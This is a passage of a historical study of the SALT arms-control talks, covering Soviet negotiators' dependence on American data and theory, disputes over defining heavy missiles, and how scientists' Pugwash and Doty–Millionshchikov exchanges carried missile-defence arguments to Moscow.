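Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington throughout SALT, described the gap frankly in May 1994, when he met other veterans of the negotiations at Musgrove, a conference centre in Georgia. "All we knew about nuclear war we knew from American sources," he said, according to the transcript edited by Savranskaya and Welch. He said the same was true of all his friends in the Foreign Ministry. Nobody had told him what Soviet military doctrine was, beyond the claim that the country was always on the defensive. He did not know how powerful Soviet missiles were, or whether a Soviet first strike could wipe out the American force.

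Soviet diplomats had no elaborate theory behind their positions, so they compared quantities. If the Americans had more of something, the Soviet side insisted on an equal number and held to that position. When the Americans moved on to scenarios and options, Dobrynin often could not tell whether they meant it or were trying to impress him. That made his telegrams to Moscow hard to write, because the Politburo wanted to know whether the Americans were serious.

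The Soviet side also used American figures and names for its own weapons. Dobrynin said that Soviet negotiators waited for the Americans to offer a number for Soviet forces, then accepted it or adjusted it a little. At a later session, according to the transcript held by the National Security Archive, he said he did not know the Russian name of the Soviet bomber that NATO called Backfire, so he wrote "Backfire" in his telegrams to Moscow. He saw one only in a photograph in an American magazine. He once asked the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, why diplomats working on the negotiations could not visit a factory or an airfield to look at the bombers, but this was impossible because the bombers were top secret. He got his information from friends in the General Staff and the KGB, one of whom would tell him something and then ask him not to say where he had heard it.

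Dobrynin gave this account from memory, fifteen to twenty-five years after the events, and he was enjoying himself. The transcript records much laughter, and he conceded at one point that he was exaggerating. He was also an ambassador and did not sit with the delegation in Helsinki, Vienna or Geneva. Other Soviet participants gave different accounts.

General Yuriy Lebedev was a military expert at SALT I and, according to the catalogue entry for *Interview with Yuriy Lebedev* (1986), a delegate from 1974 to 1979. When the interviewer for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* raised the gap, Lebedev called it a wrong impression. He said the delegation was "adequately informed about our arms" and that the officers served as its experts because they naturally knew more of the details. He added that an American delegate would often say he was not competent on some question about weapons and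 ask to bring in a specialist. Another Soviet participant, whom WGBH does not name, gave an account closer to Dobrynin's. He said the subject was "barely familiar to us" at first and that the delegation improved as it learned the other side's positions.

At Musgrove, two generals, Detinov and Starodubov, described an orderly Soviet planning process, while Sergei Tarasenko of the Foreign Ministry said there had been no planning at all. Dobrynin thought the truth was somewhere in between. He also said that the officers, diplomats and KGB men in Geneva had been a very good team, and that the problem was how little information their institutions shared with one another in Moscow.

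Lebedev and Dobrynin can both be right, because a delegation can be adequately informed if its officers have the data, even if its head does not. Lebedev also had a point about the Americans, since there is nothing shameful about sending for an expert. The Soviet diplomats were worse off because they could not check what the expert told them.

Another exchange at Musgrove suggests that the gap in strategic theory lasted longer than the shortage of facts. Dobrynin said it was ironic that neither country had ever intended a first strike, and he thought many issues could have been settled on the spot if that had been clear from the beginning. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, replied that he had worried less about an attack out of the blue than about a crisis in Europe, in which a Soviet planner might make a convincing case to his leaders for striking first. Brown found even that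 hard to believe, but thought he had to consider it. His point was that the weapons might give leaders a reason to strike first in a crisis, whatever intentions they had declared in peacetime. This was the central idea of American arms control theory, and Dobrynin still did not start from it after twenty-four years as ambassador in Washington.

### Ogarkov's complaints

In the best-known story about the gap, Ogarkov tries to keep information about Soviet weapons from Soviet diplomats. John Newhouse had published it by 1973 in *Cold Dawn*, his history of SALT I. In his version, Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and said the Americans need not reveal what they knew about Soviet weapons to the civilians on the Soviet delegation, because such information was the military's business. The closest match in the declassified record is Ogarkov's complaint to Allison in May 1970. It also concerned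 something said in front of the whole delegation, but the subject was doctrine. The two accounts may describe the same conversation or different ones.

The American arms control agency's record of the 1970 complaint appears in *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (Lambert, 1973). On 27 April, Semenov argued for a ban on producing missiles with multiple warheads. He denied that such missiles made deterrence more effective, and said that people who thought so were ignoring both countries' submarines and aircraft and reasoning as if fixed silos were the only weapons. He added that early-warning systems were improving, so an enemy's warheads might reach the silos after the missiles had been launched.

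Semenov was describing launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before there is any other evidence of one. A false alarm could then start a war. On 12 May, Smith asked whether Semenov meant that a government should launch its missiles on a "possibly fallible reading of signals". He said the United States wanted weapons that could survive an attack so that it would never have to launch on warning.

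The Americans saw Ogarkov advise Semenov not to answer until the next meeting. Ogarkov later told Allison privately that he resented the question and that Allison, as a military man, should know the answer. Allison said he didn't know it. Ogarkov then claimed that Soviet forces had been applying training doctrine taken from American manuals.

The American delegation began to suspect that the Soviets believed launch on warning was American policy. That would explain why the Soviets seemed unimpressed when the Americans worried about their own silos, which under that policy would be empty before Soviet missiles arrived. The delegation told Washington that leaving the Soviets unsure might have some deterrent value, but decided that the misunderstanding was too dangerous.

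On 15 May, Semenov said he had not been talking about accidental launches. He pointed out that Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, had told a Senate subcommittee three days earlier about a suggestion that the United States adopt launch on warning. Semenov took this to mean that the administration had considered it. Smith replied on 19 May that the idea had come from private individuals and members of Congress, and that Laird had called it very dangerous. Smith added that he would welcome a similar Soviet statement. Semenov thanked him for the clarification, and Grinevsky later told Garthoff that the Soviet side considered the question closed.

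The Soviet delegation was following Senate testimony almost as it happened but misunderstood it. The officer, not a diplomat, said his side had been using American manuals, so Dobrynin's remark about American sources also applied to at least some of the military. The exchange did some good, because the Americans corrected a dangerous Soviet misunderstanding of American policy. But on this question the Americans, who were better informed, told the Soviets more than they learned in return, since they still did not know whether the Soviet Union would launch on warning.

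### The undefined "heavy" missile

The Interim Agreement of 1972 limited launchers, so the size of the missile each launcher could hold mattered a great deal, because a larger missile can carry more warheads. The Soviet Union had about 300 launchers for the SS-9, which was far bigger than the American Minuteman, and the American government badly wanted to stop the Soviets from building more. Kissinger's office still expected critics to say the 1972 agreements did nothing to reduce the offensive threats facing the United States, as its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) for the Moscow summit show.

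Article II barred both countries from converting launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for heavy ones, to keep the number of heavy missiles from growing. The rule needed a definition of "heavy", but the Soviet delegation refused to agree to one. The Americans responded with a unilateral statement that they would regard a missile as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet side did not accept the statement and so was not bound by it.

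The two sides agreed that neither would increase the dimensions of its silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent, but they did not say clearly whether this applied to one dimension or to both. A silo that is 15 per cent deeper has 15 per cent more volume. If it is also 15 per cent wider, the increase is about 52 per cent, which is enough room for quite a different missile.

The Soviet Union then put such a missile, the SS-19, into silos that had held the much smaller SS-11. The SS-19 carried up to six warheads. The CIA analyst David Sullivan called this deception. According to a press report in the CIA's online reading room, he argued that the Soviets were already producing the SS-19 in May 1972 and refused to define "heavy" because any reasonable definition would have included it. Sullivan dated production too early, since flight tests began only in 1973, but Soviet designers were already working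 on the missile in 1972, so the motive he suggested is plausible.

If he was right about the motive, the missing definition had little to do with Soviet ignorance, because someone in Moscow understood what a definition would rule out and told the delegation to refuse one. Semenov did not need to know about the SS-19 to carry out that instruction. If he didn't know, that may even have helped, since he could not let the reason slip. The Americans had more strategic theory and knew why large missiles mattered, but they did not know for certain what the Soviet design bureaus were about to produce, which mattered more here.

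The definition of a heavy missile stayed unsettled for years. In November 1975 it was still on the list of unresolved issues that accompanies the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975). In March 1977 the Carter administration proposed deep cuts, including cuts in heavy missiles, and Moscow refused. Lebedev gave the threat to the heavy missiles as the first reason. Dobrynin said the proposal did not surprise Moscow, which had been hearing about deep cuts for four months. In his account, the Soviet leaders were mainly angry that Carter had set aside the Vladivostok framework and was pressing them on human rights. Better experts would not have done much to reduce that anger. Gromyko later accepted that it had been a mistake not to make a counter-offer.

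After seven years, the two governments agreed on a definition in the SALT II treaty of 1979, whose text is in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. A heavy missile was one with a greater launch weight or throw weight (the load it can carry) than the heaviest light missile that either side had deployed when the treaty was signed. That missile was the SS-19, which had caused the dispute and still counted as light under the new definition.

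American experts disagreed about how much the United States had lost. General Edward Rowny, who took Allison's place on the delegation, said in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that SALT II let the Soviets keep heavy missiles but allowed the Americans none. Allison thought people who worried about heavy missiles were too focused on counting individual weapons. A limit on throw weight was easy to evade, because better propellant would let a missile of the same size lift more and nobody could check which propellant it used. He preferred to compare the two forces as a whole.

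### From American figures to an agreed data base

The numbers in SALT I support much of what Dobrynin said. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union 950 launchers on submarines. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* from 1972, Kissinger told Soviet negotiators that Brezhnev had given him a paper listing 62 submarines and 950 launchers. Kissinger had assumed the Soviets were working from figures he had earlier given Dobrynin. He added that it made no difference to him how they had arrived at 62, so they may have made their own calculation.

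The number of submarines the Soviet Union already had determined how many more it could build before it had to retire older weapons. Kissinger said his government did not believe that the Soviet Union had 48 of its newer Y-class boats, and that the Senate would not ratify an agreement that let the Soviet Union keep building without retiring anything. The two sides could agree on a ceiling of 950 and still disagree about how close the Soviet Union was to it. The figures also went out of date quickly. During the SALT I talks, Soviet land-based missiles rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500, according to Russian Life.

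SALT II required reductions, and nobody can verify a reduction without an agreed starting point. The two governments therefore signed a list of the weapons each had on 1 November 1978. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the list. The totals in the last row are sums of the rows above.

| Weapons on 1 November 1978 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers of land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
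| – of these, for missiles with MIRVs | 550 | 576 |
| Launchers on submarines | 656 | 950 |
| – of these, for missiles with MIRVs | 496 | 128 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,284 | 2,504 |

The treaty set a ceiling of 2,400, which would fall to 2,250 from January 1981. On these figures, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 104 weapons to meet the first ceiling and a total of 254 to meet the second. The United States was already under the first and 34 above the second. It also had 1,046 launchers for missiles with MIRVs, compared with 704 for the Soviet Union.

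Dobrynin told the Musgrove conference that the Russians had never mentioned a figure for their own nuclear arms at any point in the talks. This list shows he was wrong, at least if he meant it literally. He may still have been right that the Americans usually proposed such numbers and the Soviet side corrected them. Either way, a Soviet diplomat in 1979 could work out what the treaty required by subtracting from a figure his own government had signed.

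He could not work out much more than that, because the list gives no information on accuracy, on how well silos would withstand an attack, or on how many missiles would survive one, which are the figures that matter for strategic stability. It also omits the Backfire. Rowny considered it an intercontinental bomber and counted its omission among the American concessions.

### Where the Soviet side was stronger

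The Soviets had the advantage of continuity at the negotiating table. Rowny noticed that most of the Soviets who worked on SALT II had also worked on SALT I and stayed until the end. He told the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that American representatives changed every year or two, and that he was the only one who served on the team from start to finish. This was a little unfair to Ralph Earle. The State Department's list of officials has Earle on the delegation from 1973, first as a representative, then as alternate chairman, and as its chief from September 1978. But Rowny was right about the general pattern. Semenov still headed the Soviet delegation in October 1977, when the Americans were on their third chief.

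Some of this turnover was deliberate. Senator Henry Jackson disliked the 1972 agreements and urged Nixon to replace the people who had negotiated them. In January 1973, after the election, the administration removed most of the team. It took Garthoff off SALT and told him to look for an ordinary diplomatic post. Allison had refused to confirm Jackson's claim that a Soviet first strike would destroy 96 per cent of the Minuteman missiles, a figure he regarded as back-of-the-envelope arithmetic, and he lost his place and retired that spring. Allison considered Rowny, whom Jackson had picked, an able officer who did not know the subject. Wolfe records that Ogarkov, by contrast, became Chief of the General Staff in January 1977.

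American secrecy also hurt the American delegation. From the spring of 1971, Smith's team knew that Kissinger was negotiating separately with Dobrynin but did not know what they were saying. Allison assumed that the Soviet delegates did know. He was appalled to learn that the private talks had left out submarine missiles, and he could not believe that anyone had agreed to the complicated formula that later covered them. The United States had plenty of experts on submarine missiles, but Kissinger was not using the ones on the delegation.

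Soviet negotiators were also patient. William Van Cleave, a former adviser to the American delegation, told senators in the U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation* (1973) that the Soviets needed to do little more than repeat basic principles while the Americans moved from one position to another. In the first days of SALT I, the Soviets raised the issue of American aircraft based in Europe, because these could reach Soviet territory. They set the issue aside in 1972, brought it back in SALT II and conceded it at Vladivostok in 1974. Even then, according to Lebedev, Semenov made clear that they had only put it off until the next round. Holding a position this way requires instructions that stay the same for years and negotiators who remember their earlier statements, but not much theory.

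Dobrynin saw the disadvantage of such instructions. His own told him not to compromise on an issue, or merely to inform the Americans of the Soviet position, and gave him no idea of what Moscow really wanted. A negotiator who knows so little is hard to persuade to give up a position, but he is also badly placed to spot a trade that would suit both sides. Some of the questions that the Americans thought came from Gromyko were Dobrynin's own attempts to find out what was going on.

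The Soviets also sought small advantages. Rowny complained to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that the Soviets wanted equal speaking time for each person, which gave them twice as much as he had. Before the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks began in 1982, he arranged for the two sides to have equal numbers. When he arrived in Geneva, the Soviets had a chief and six negotiators, while the Americans had a chief and five. Viktor Karpov, the Soviet negotiator, said he knew nothing about the arrangement.

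### What Soviet negotiators had learned by the 1980s

Veteran American negotiators told The Christian Science Monitor in 1985, for its article *The Soviet style of negotiation*, that Soviet civilians had become much better informed about American weapons and had more control over a negotiation than the military did. The Americans still tended to know more about both sides' arsenals. The negotiators also thought the Soviets still had less freedom than the Americans to negotiate and usually waited for the United States to make the first move.

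Lebedev, who had found the subject "barely familiar" in 1969, could later explain the economics of the American Safeguard system to a television crew. He said it needed at least three interceptors to stop one incoming missile, and each cost as much as the missile. He explained just as easily that the SALT II rules identified heavy bombers by type, listing Tupolevs and Myasishchevs on one side and B-52s on the other. Soviet delegates were now using their own names for at least some of their weapons.

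At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet side itself proposed a counting rule. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who had succeeded Ogarkov as Chief of the General Staff, suggested counting a bomber that carried only bombs as one weapon under a ceiling of 6,000. Rowny had discussed the idea a month earlier with a Soviet general, Nikolai Chervov, and a diplomat, Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, so by then a Soviet officer and a Soviet civilian could work on such a rule together in front of an American. Rowny told the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that Akhromeyev was the only person on the Soviet side at the all-night session who spoke no English, and that he himself was the only American there who spoke some Russian.

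## How American ideas reached Soviet experts

Soviet negotiators learned much of their strategic theory during the SALT talks, but some Soviet scientists and scholars had been arguing about it with Americans for years before then. Missile defence is the best test of whether those arguments affected Soviet policy. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American case against missile defences, but in May 1972 his government signed a treaty that limited each country to two missile defence sites.

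### Kosygin's objection

President Johnson came to Glassboro hoping to announce talks on missile defence. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* (Read, 1967) summarises the discussions there. Kosygin told Johnson that offensive weapons caused far more of the world's tension than ABM systems did. At lunch, Robert McNamara urged limits on both. Kosygin asked what mankind could hope to gain if the two countries gave up missile defence but kept developing other weapons. He complained that McNamara took a "commercial approach", and later told Johnson he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Two days later, Kosygin said that talk of cutting military budgets could only be academic while the war in Vietnam continued.

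Marshall Shulman, an American specialist on Soviet foreign policy, told the Musgrove conference that Glassboro had revealed a gap between the two countries' understandings of nuclear weapons, according to Savranskaya and Welch. There was a gap, but Kosygin had already heard the American argument against missile defence. He had discussed the subject in London in February 1967 with the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, and the foreign secretary, George Brown. A British diplomat let an American official take notes from the record, and the notes survive in the U.S. Department of State's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). Kosygin said he "fully understood" that defences on one side would lead the other to build more offensive weapons, and that any child knew offensive weapons were cheaper. But he called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what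 kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said that if all countries perfected their defences, nuclear war would be neutralised and mankind could live in peace.

Kosygin could therefore state McNamara's argument four months before McNamara put it to him over lunch. He disliked its moral premise, much as Donald Brennan did in the United States, and he expected governments that saved money on missile defences to spend it on more missiles. He also seems to have believed that the Americans wanted to limit only defences, although both McNamara and Johnson told him otherwise at Glassboro. But he told the British that Moscow had made no final decision, and that he did not want to develop ABM systems because they were very expensive.

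That August, Anatoly Dobrynin told the American ambassador in Moscow that opponents of an agreement, by whom he clearly meant the Soviet military, could raise technical arguments that a diplomat could not dispute. Senior scientists could answer such arguments, and by then several had spent years listening to the American case.

### Pugwash and the smaller study group

The Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village that hosted the first in 1957, brought together scientists from both blocs and from neutral countries. They were an early form of what people now call Track II dialogue, in which unofficial experts from rival countries discuss matters their governments dispute. At the twelfth conference, held in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, gave a paper on missile defence and the arms race.

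Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet delegation at later meetings, recalled hearing Ruina argue in 1964 for a ban on defensive systems. He and his colleagues had not thought the proposal worth analysing. They took it for granted that nobody could ban defences without also dealing with offensive weapons, and the Soviet public remembered the destruction of the Second World War too vividly to accept such a ban.

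The proposal also reached Moscow officially. According to Nazarkin (2021), William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, suggested to Dobrynin in January 1964 that both countries renounce major ABM systems. Soviet officials could therefore have learned of the idea from the beginning without Pugwash, though the scientists could add an explanation and the chance to argue back.

Large conferences are a poor place for that, so some of the Americans organised a smaller group. The archive guide for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)* dates its beginnings to 1961. Brennan, who would later campaign for massive defences, chaired it in 1962. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, took over in 1963 with money from the Ford Foundation and stayed until the project ended in 1975. Millionshchikov secured the cooperation of the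 Soviet Academy of Sciences. According to the National Security Archive, he was the Academy's vice-president, a former deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute of nuclear research, and chairman of the Soviet Pugwash committee. The first meeting was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964, informal and off the record. Contact was patchy after that, and in December 1967 Doty regretted that the two sides had not kept in close touch for three years. In Moscow the group sometimes met at the Academy's Presidium, as the physicist Richard Garwin recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*.

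The Dartmouth conferences were a separate series, named after the American college where they began. Adler dates the first to 1959, though 1960 is the more usual date. They brought together prominent private citizens more than weapons specialists, so they were better suited to learning how influential people in the other country thought than to working out how interceptors would affect a deterrent. The table also includes a series that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), an American contract research organisation, began after the ABM Treaty.

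| Channel | Meetings | Participants | Connection to Soviet decision makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash conferences | From 1957; twelve by early 1964 | Scientists from many countries | The Academy's Pugwash committee under Millionshchikov |
| Doty–Millionshchikov group | 1964 to 1975, irregular at first | Small teams of scientists and scholars | Senior academicians, one of them later a SALT delegate |
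| Dartmouth conferences | From 1959 or 1960 | Prominent private citizens | Participants' own contacts |
| SRI symposia | 1973, 1974 and 1975 | American academics and analysts; staff of IMEMO and ISKAN | Institute directors and government observers |

### What Soviet readers could learn from print

Anyone in Moscow with access to American publications could follow the argument without meeting an American, as people at the institutes did by reading Schelling. In November 1971, six months before the treaty, ISKAN's journal published an article by V. V. Larionov, head of the institute's military section, on how the American concept of "strategic sufficiency" had changed.

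The scientists also carried printed material to one another. On 7 December 1967, Doty (1967) sent Millionshchikov copies of an article by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, and asked him to distribute them to his colleagues. He had assembled the package hurriedly because a friend was leaving for Moscow that night. At the end of the month he handed out McNamara's speech announcing the light American missile defence. A discussion paper by Jerome Wiesner, formerly President Kennedy's science adviser, had already circulated in Russian translation.

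Print had a great advantage for a suspicious reader because it showed Americans disagreeing with each other. In the popular magazine *Look*, Wiesner had attacked his own government's decision to build an ABM system. A Soviet analyst who read both Wiesner and McNamara would have found a serious case against missile defence, and would have seen that the administration largely accepted that case but was building a system anyway.

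### Three days in Moscow, December 1967

The best record of these conversations covers the Doty–Millionshchikov group's meeting at the House of Scientists in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967. The American secretary's account, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), is about fifty pages long. Doty brought Wiesner, Ruina, the weapons analyst George Rathjens and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who advised the White House. Millionshchikov's team included the physicists Lev Artsimovich and Pyotr Kapitsa, the rocket specialist Anatoly Blagonravov, the historian Vladimir Khvostov and Georgy Arbatov. Igor Glagolev, who ran IMEMO's disarmament group, sat in the back row and did not speak.

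Aleksandr Shchukin also attended, two years before his arrival in Helsinki surprised Western analysts. Kissinger and Wiesner spent three days in the same room with him. His name is misspelled throughout the American record.

Doty opened with the theory of stable deterrence and the upward spiral that missile defences would cause. The Soviets asked good questions. Shchukin asked whether the Americans meant that ABM systems had triggered MIRVs, and Rathjens said yes, it was already happening. Kapitsa asked how Soviet mobile missiles differed from American Polaris submarines, which Americans had praised for years because an enemy could not find them. Rathjens replied that submarines were large and the other side could count them during construction. Wiesner added that nobody would know how many mobile missiles a "sausage factory" had turned out. Kapitsa had correctly applied the American criterion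 of survivability, and the Americans needed a second criterion, verification, to answer him.

The Americans also had an argument designed for Soviet listeners, that missile defences could block arms reductions. Soviet diplomats had proposed that each superpower keep only a small "nuclear umbrella" of missiles on the way to complete disarmament. Wiesner had once imagined an umbrella of one or two hundred. At that level, he said, missile defence would be extremely unsettling, because even a modest system might cancel the whole deterrent. If missiles were abolished, a defence could be useful against a few that someone had hidden. Doty then asked whether the people who first developed missile defences had considered that these systems might block the reductions everyone said they wanted. Artsimovich replied that the Soviets had never distinguished between thin and thick defences, and that perhaps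 the people who had introduced the distinction should have thought about it.

Shchukin resisted more directly. He repeated at length that improving one's defences was perfectly moral. He agreed with Blagonravov that designers would go on making missiles more accurate and reliable whether or not the other side had defences, and that defences might affect only the number of missiles. He also found a weak point in the American idea of a harmless thin system, saying that a defence too thin to affect the balance would be a "cobweb" that would not protect anyone from a missile attack.

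The Soviet scientists still had little faith in missile defence. Blagonravov said that no existing defence was fully effective, and Millionshchikov thought an absolutely thick one was inconceivable. Their agenda included ways of reducing ABM systems and "keeping them thin". When Wiesner asked Millionshchikov whether he really wanted to discuss that, he said he did, but that "our information is also too thin" to go into detail.

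The Americans had changed their minds as well. Soviet participants said again and again how pleased they were that their guests would now discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, which they had not done in 1964. Wiesner's paper conceded the point openly and set out four possibilities:

1. Let the arms race run its course.
2. Ban defences and freeze offensive weapons.
3. Ban defences and cut offensive weapons.
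4. Limit offensive weapons and allow limited defences.

Khvostov preferred the last of these, and the 1972 accords came closest to it. The usual picture of American teachers and Soviet pupils is therefore incomplete. The Soviet side eventually accepted very low limits on defence, but only after the Americans had accepted the Soviet demand to negotiate about both offence and defence.

Facts were harder to get than theory. Doty said the United States had about 2,200 delivery vehicles and asked at what level the Soviet Union would stop building. Millionshchikov answered with remarks about trust, Soviet peacemaking between India and Pakistan, and Vietnam, which had already taken up the whole second day. Rathjens asked whether the Soviet defences known as the Tallinn line were meant to stop bombers or missiles, and warned that Washington would probably assume both, but he did not find out. Some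 of the academicians may have known the answer but been unable to give it.

Millionshchikov would not yet take the questions to his government. If he recommended them to a Soviet leader, he said, he would be examined "as if he were a student", and he did not want to be unable to answer. He evidently expected that he could get a hearing, but thought he had to master the subject first. He and Doty drew up eleven questions to study in the meantime. One was whether both countries could deploy only the forces they needed for a second strike. Another was whether to treat the defence of cities separately from the defence of missile sites, which the ABM Treaty later settled by allowing one site of each kind.

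### Adler's thesis and Evangelista's evidence

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler explains how the treaty came about. No leader had experienced nuclear war, so their expectations about it depended on theories. A group of American experts had developed one by the early 1960s, and the American government chose it as the basis for negotiation. Experts and officials then spread it to the Soviet Union, until the two governments could base a treaty on it. Adler compares this process to evolution, in that ideas compete, governments select a few, and institutions preserve those and pass them on. He stresses that the experts' community began as a national one. Soviet experts did not have to belong to it for the idea to spread.

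The American government adopted the theory less fully than this outline suggests. Sentinel, McNamara's light missile defence, was to have fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Hawaii and Alaska. Nixon replaced it with Safeguard and kept building. Washington treated the theory as a reason to negotiate but did not base its decisions about what to build on it, and Soviet officials could see both.

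The spread of the idea to Soviet scientists is well documented. In 1964 they refused to analyse a ban on defences, but in December 1967 they proposed limits on defence as an agenda item. How the idea passed from the scientists to the Politburo is harder to explain. Kosygin knew the argument in February 1967 and still rejected it in June, so hearing it was clearly not enough to persuade him.

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista tried to trace that last step through Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers from both sides. He covers missile defence under Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Gorbachev. He concludes that contacts across the Iron Curtain sometimes played a crucial role in Soviet policy, because they supplied a closed society with information and ideas and encouraged moderate responses over hard-line ones. In a review also titled *Unarmed Forces*, Abrams (2001) describes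 how Evangelista follows the growing understanding that defences might increase instability, which led to the treaty of 1972. Leaders listened to the scientists because they thought them credible. In *Arms Control Physics*, published in Physics Today, the physicist Frank von Hippel writes that two of these scientists, Artsimovich and Millionshchikov, helped to persuade their government after the 1964 talks.

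There is less written evidence than one would like of how American ideas reached Soviet experts. In March 1994, while still working on his book, Evangelista told an acquaintance that the Soviet archives did not contain as much as one might hope, according to Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994). In *Pugwash literature review*, Rubinson (2019) writes that Pugwash's influence is hard to study because its conferences were private and its structure was complicated. Kubbig (1998), who used sources that scholars had not yet examined systematically, found that Pugwash mattered as a forum for communication but had clear limits. Interviews can fill some of the gaps, but people who spent years at such meetings naturally remember them as important.

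### Other reasons to limit missile defence

The Soviet government had several reasons to sign that did not depend on American theory. Adler himself lists some, including the American lead in technology, the arrival of MIRVs and the wish to make parity official.

Kosygin told the British in February 1967 that missile defence was very costly, but Moscow did not agree to talks until the middle of 1968. The leadership already knew about the expense, so it can't explain the later change of policy unless the estimates rose in between. Soviet budget papers from that period would show whether they did.

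Soviet engineers' own doubts about missile defence are harder to date. Blagonravov and Millionshchikov expressed doubts in December 1967, and Andrei Sakharov did so in his 1968 essay. By then Americans had been making the same case to Soviet scientists for four years, so these statements don't show whether the doubts arose independently. A sceptical Soviet test report from before 1964 would show that they did. The doubts also make the treaty easier to explain without a theory of stability, because a government that thinks its defences won't work gives up little by limiting them.

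*Fear of an American lead* fits the dates best. The Soviet Union had paraded an ABM missile in November 1964 and was installing a system around Moscow. Kosygin told the British in February 1967 that the United States was doing less in this field than his own country, so a ban then would have restricted the Soviet side more. Seven months later McNamara announced Sentinel, and by the time SALT opened Nixon was building Safeguard. A ban would now stop an American programme that had better electronics. At the December meeting, Artsimovich spoke passionately about how badly Soviet science needed American computers. Wiesner told him that advanced computers were an essential part of an ABM system, which was one reason Washington would not sell them. The Soviet Union now had more reason to want a ban than when Kosygin spoke in London, although his understanding of the argument had not obviously improved.

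By 1969 the Soviet Union had about as many land-based missiles as the United States, so an agreement could record the two countries as equals. This parity explains why Moscow would negotiate then and not in 1964, but it does not explain why the limit on defences was so low. The two countries would have been just as equal with two thousand interceptors each.

Stability theory supports a ceiling of two hundred interceptors, but a government that feared losing a race in missile defence would also want one, so we cannot tell from the treaty's terms which explanation is right. We might be able to tell from papers showing how the Politburo reached its position between the summer of 1967 and the opening of SALT. Adler's account would be much stronger if the Politburo's advisers wrote about first strikes and instability, and much weaker if they wrote about American radars.

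*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study of Track II diplomacy, takes a middle position. It argues that the discussions were necessary for Soviet negotiators to propose extensive limits on defences and to be enthusiastic about them, but that bargaining at SALT might have produced the treaty anyway. It is hard to show that the discussions were necessary from a single case, especially one in which the American programme was changing at the same time. The December 1967 record gives good support to the more modest claim that the scientists made a low limit easier for Moscow to understand and defend.

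### Signing the treaty without accepting the theory

In the preamble to the ABM Treaty, both governments declared that limits on missile defence would help to curb the offensive arms race and reduce the risk of nuclear war. The Soviet government thus endorsed McNamara's conclusion, but it may not have believed his reasons. The treaty allowed it to keep the defences around Moscow, and it later fitted its new missiles with MIRVs, as the United States had already begun to do. A government that fully accepted the theory would have worried that these missiles threatened the other side's silos.

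The Americans did not all have the same reasons either. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival as possible aims of limiting weapons, and argues that the ABM Treaty succeeded because its supporters managed to pursue all three. A senator could vote for the treaty to save money or to hold back the Soviet programme, without any view on who would be tempted to strike first.

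The SRI symposia offer some evidence of what Soviet institute staff thought after the treaty. They grew out of a trip to Moscow in spring 1972, when IMEMO's director hosted Richard Foster, the director of SRI's Strategic Studies Center. The first took place in Washington in April 1973, too late to have influenced the treaty. *U.S./USSR Strategic and Economic Issues* (Foster, 1975) reports on the second, held in Moscow in September 1974 under a contract with the Pentagon's research agency. The Americans included Shulman, the historian Richard Pipes and RAND's Thomas Wolfe. The Soviet participants included Arbatov, several retired officers and Yevgeny Primakov, then IMEMO's deputy director. The rules forbade propaganda, direct quotation of named speakers, and lecturing the other side about its own national interests.

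The main dispute was over a proposal by James Schlesinger, the American Secretary of Defense, to have the option of small nuclear strikes on selected targets. Soviet speakers asked how anyone could tell a limited strike from the first wave of an all-out attack. They said that the idea made nuclear war respectable, and that more targets would require more missiles. An American who believed in assured destruction could have made all of these objections. One Soviet participant conceded that the world had so far found nothing better than deterrence, though it must keep looking. But others said that Soviet doctrine was for worldwide war and had no place for limited strikes, which is a claim about how to fight and doesn't rest on a theory of stability.

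After the symposium, the American participants briefed officials from several agencies in Washington. The Soviet institutes never sent the tapes of the discussion that they had promised. Soviet government observers were due to attend, but at least one speaker doubted that the conversation would get far in Moscow. This speaker compared Schlesinger's plan to a duel in which both men aimed only at the right hand. The speaker said that Soviet missiles would aim at the heart, and that nothing said at the seminar would reach "the ears of those who know where the missiles are aimed".

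## Velikhov and the civilian experts of the 1980s

The institute staff who met Americans in the 1970s had reason to doubt that their conversations reached anyone who controlled Soviet missiles. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov was in a better position to reach such people because, in the early 1980s, he advised the Central Committee on secret weapons projects while also discussing arms control with American scientists.

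### A physicist with access to both governments' experts

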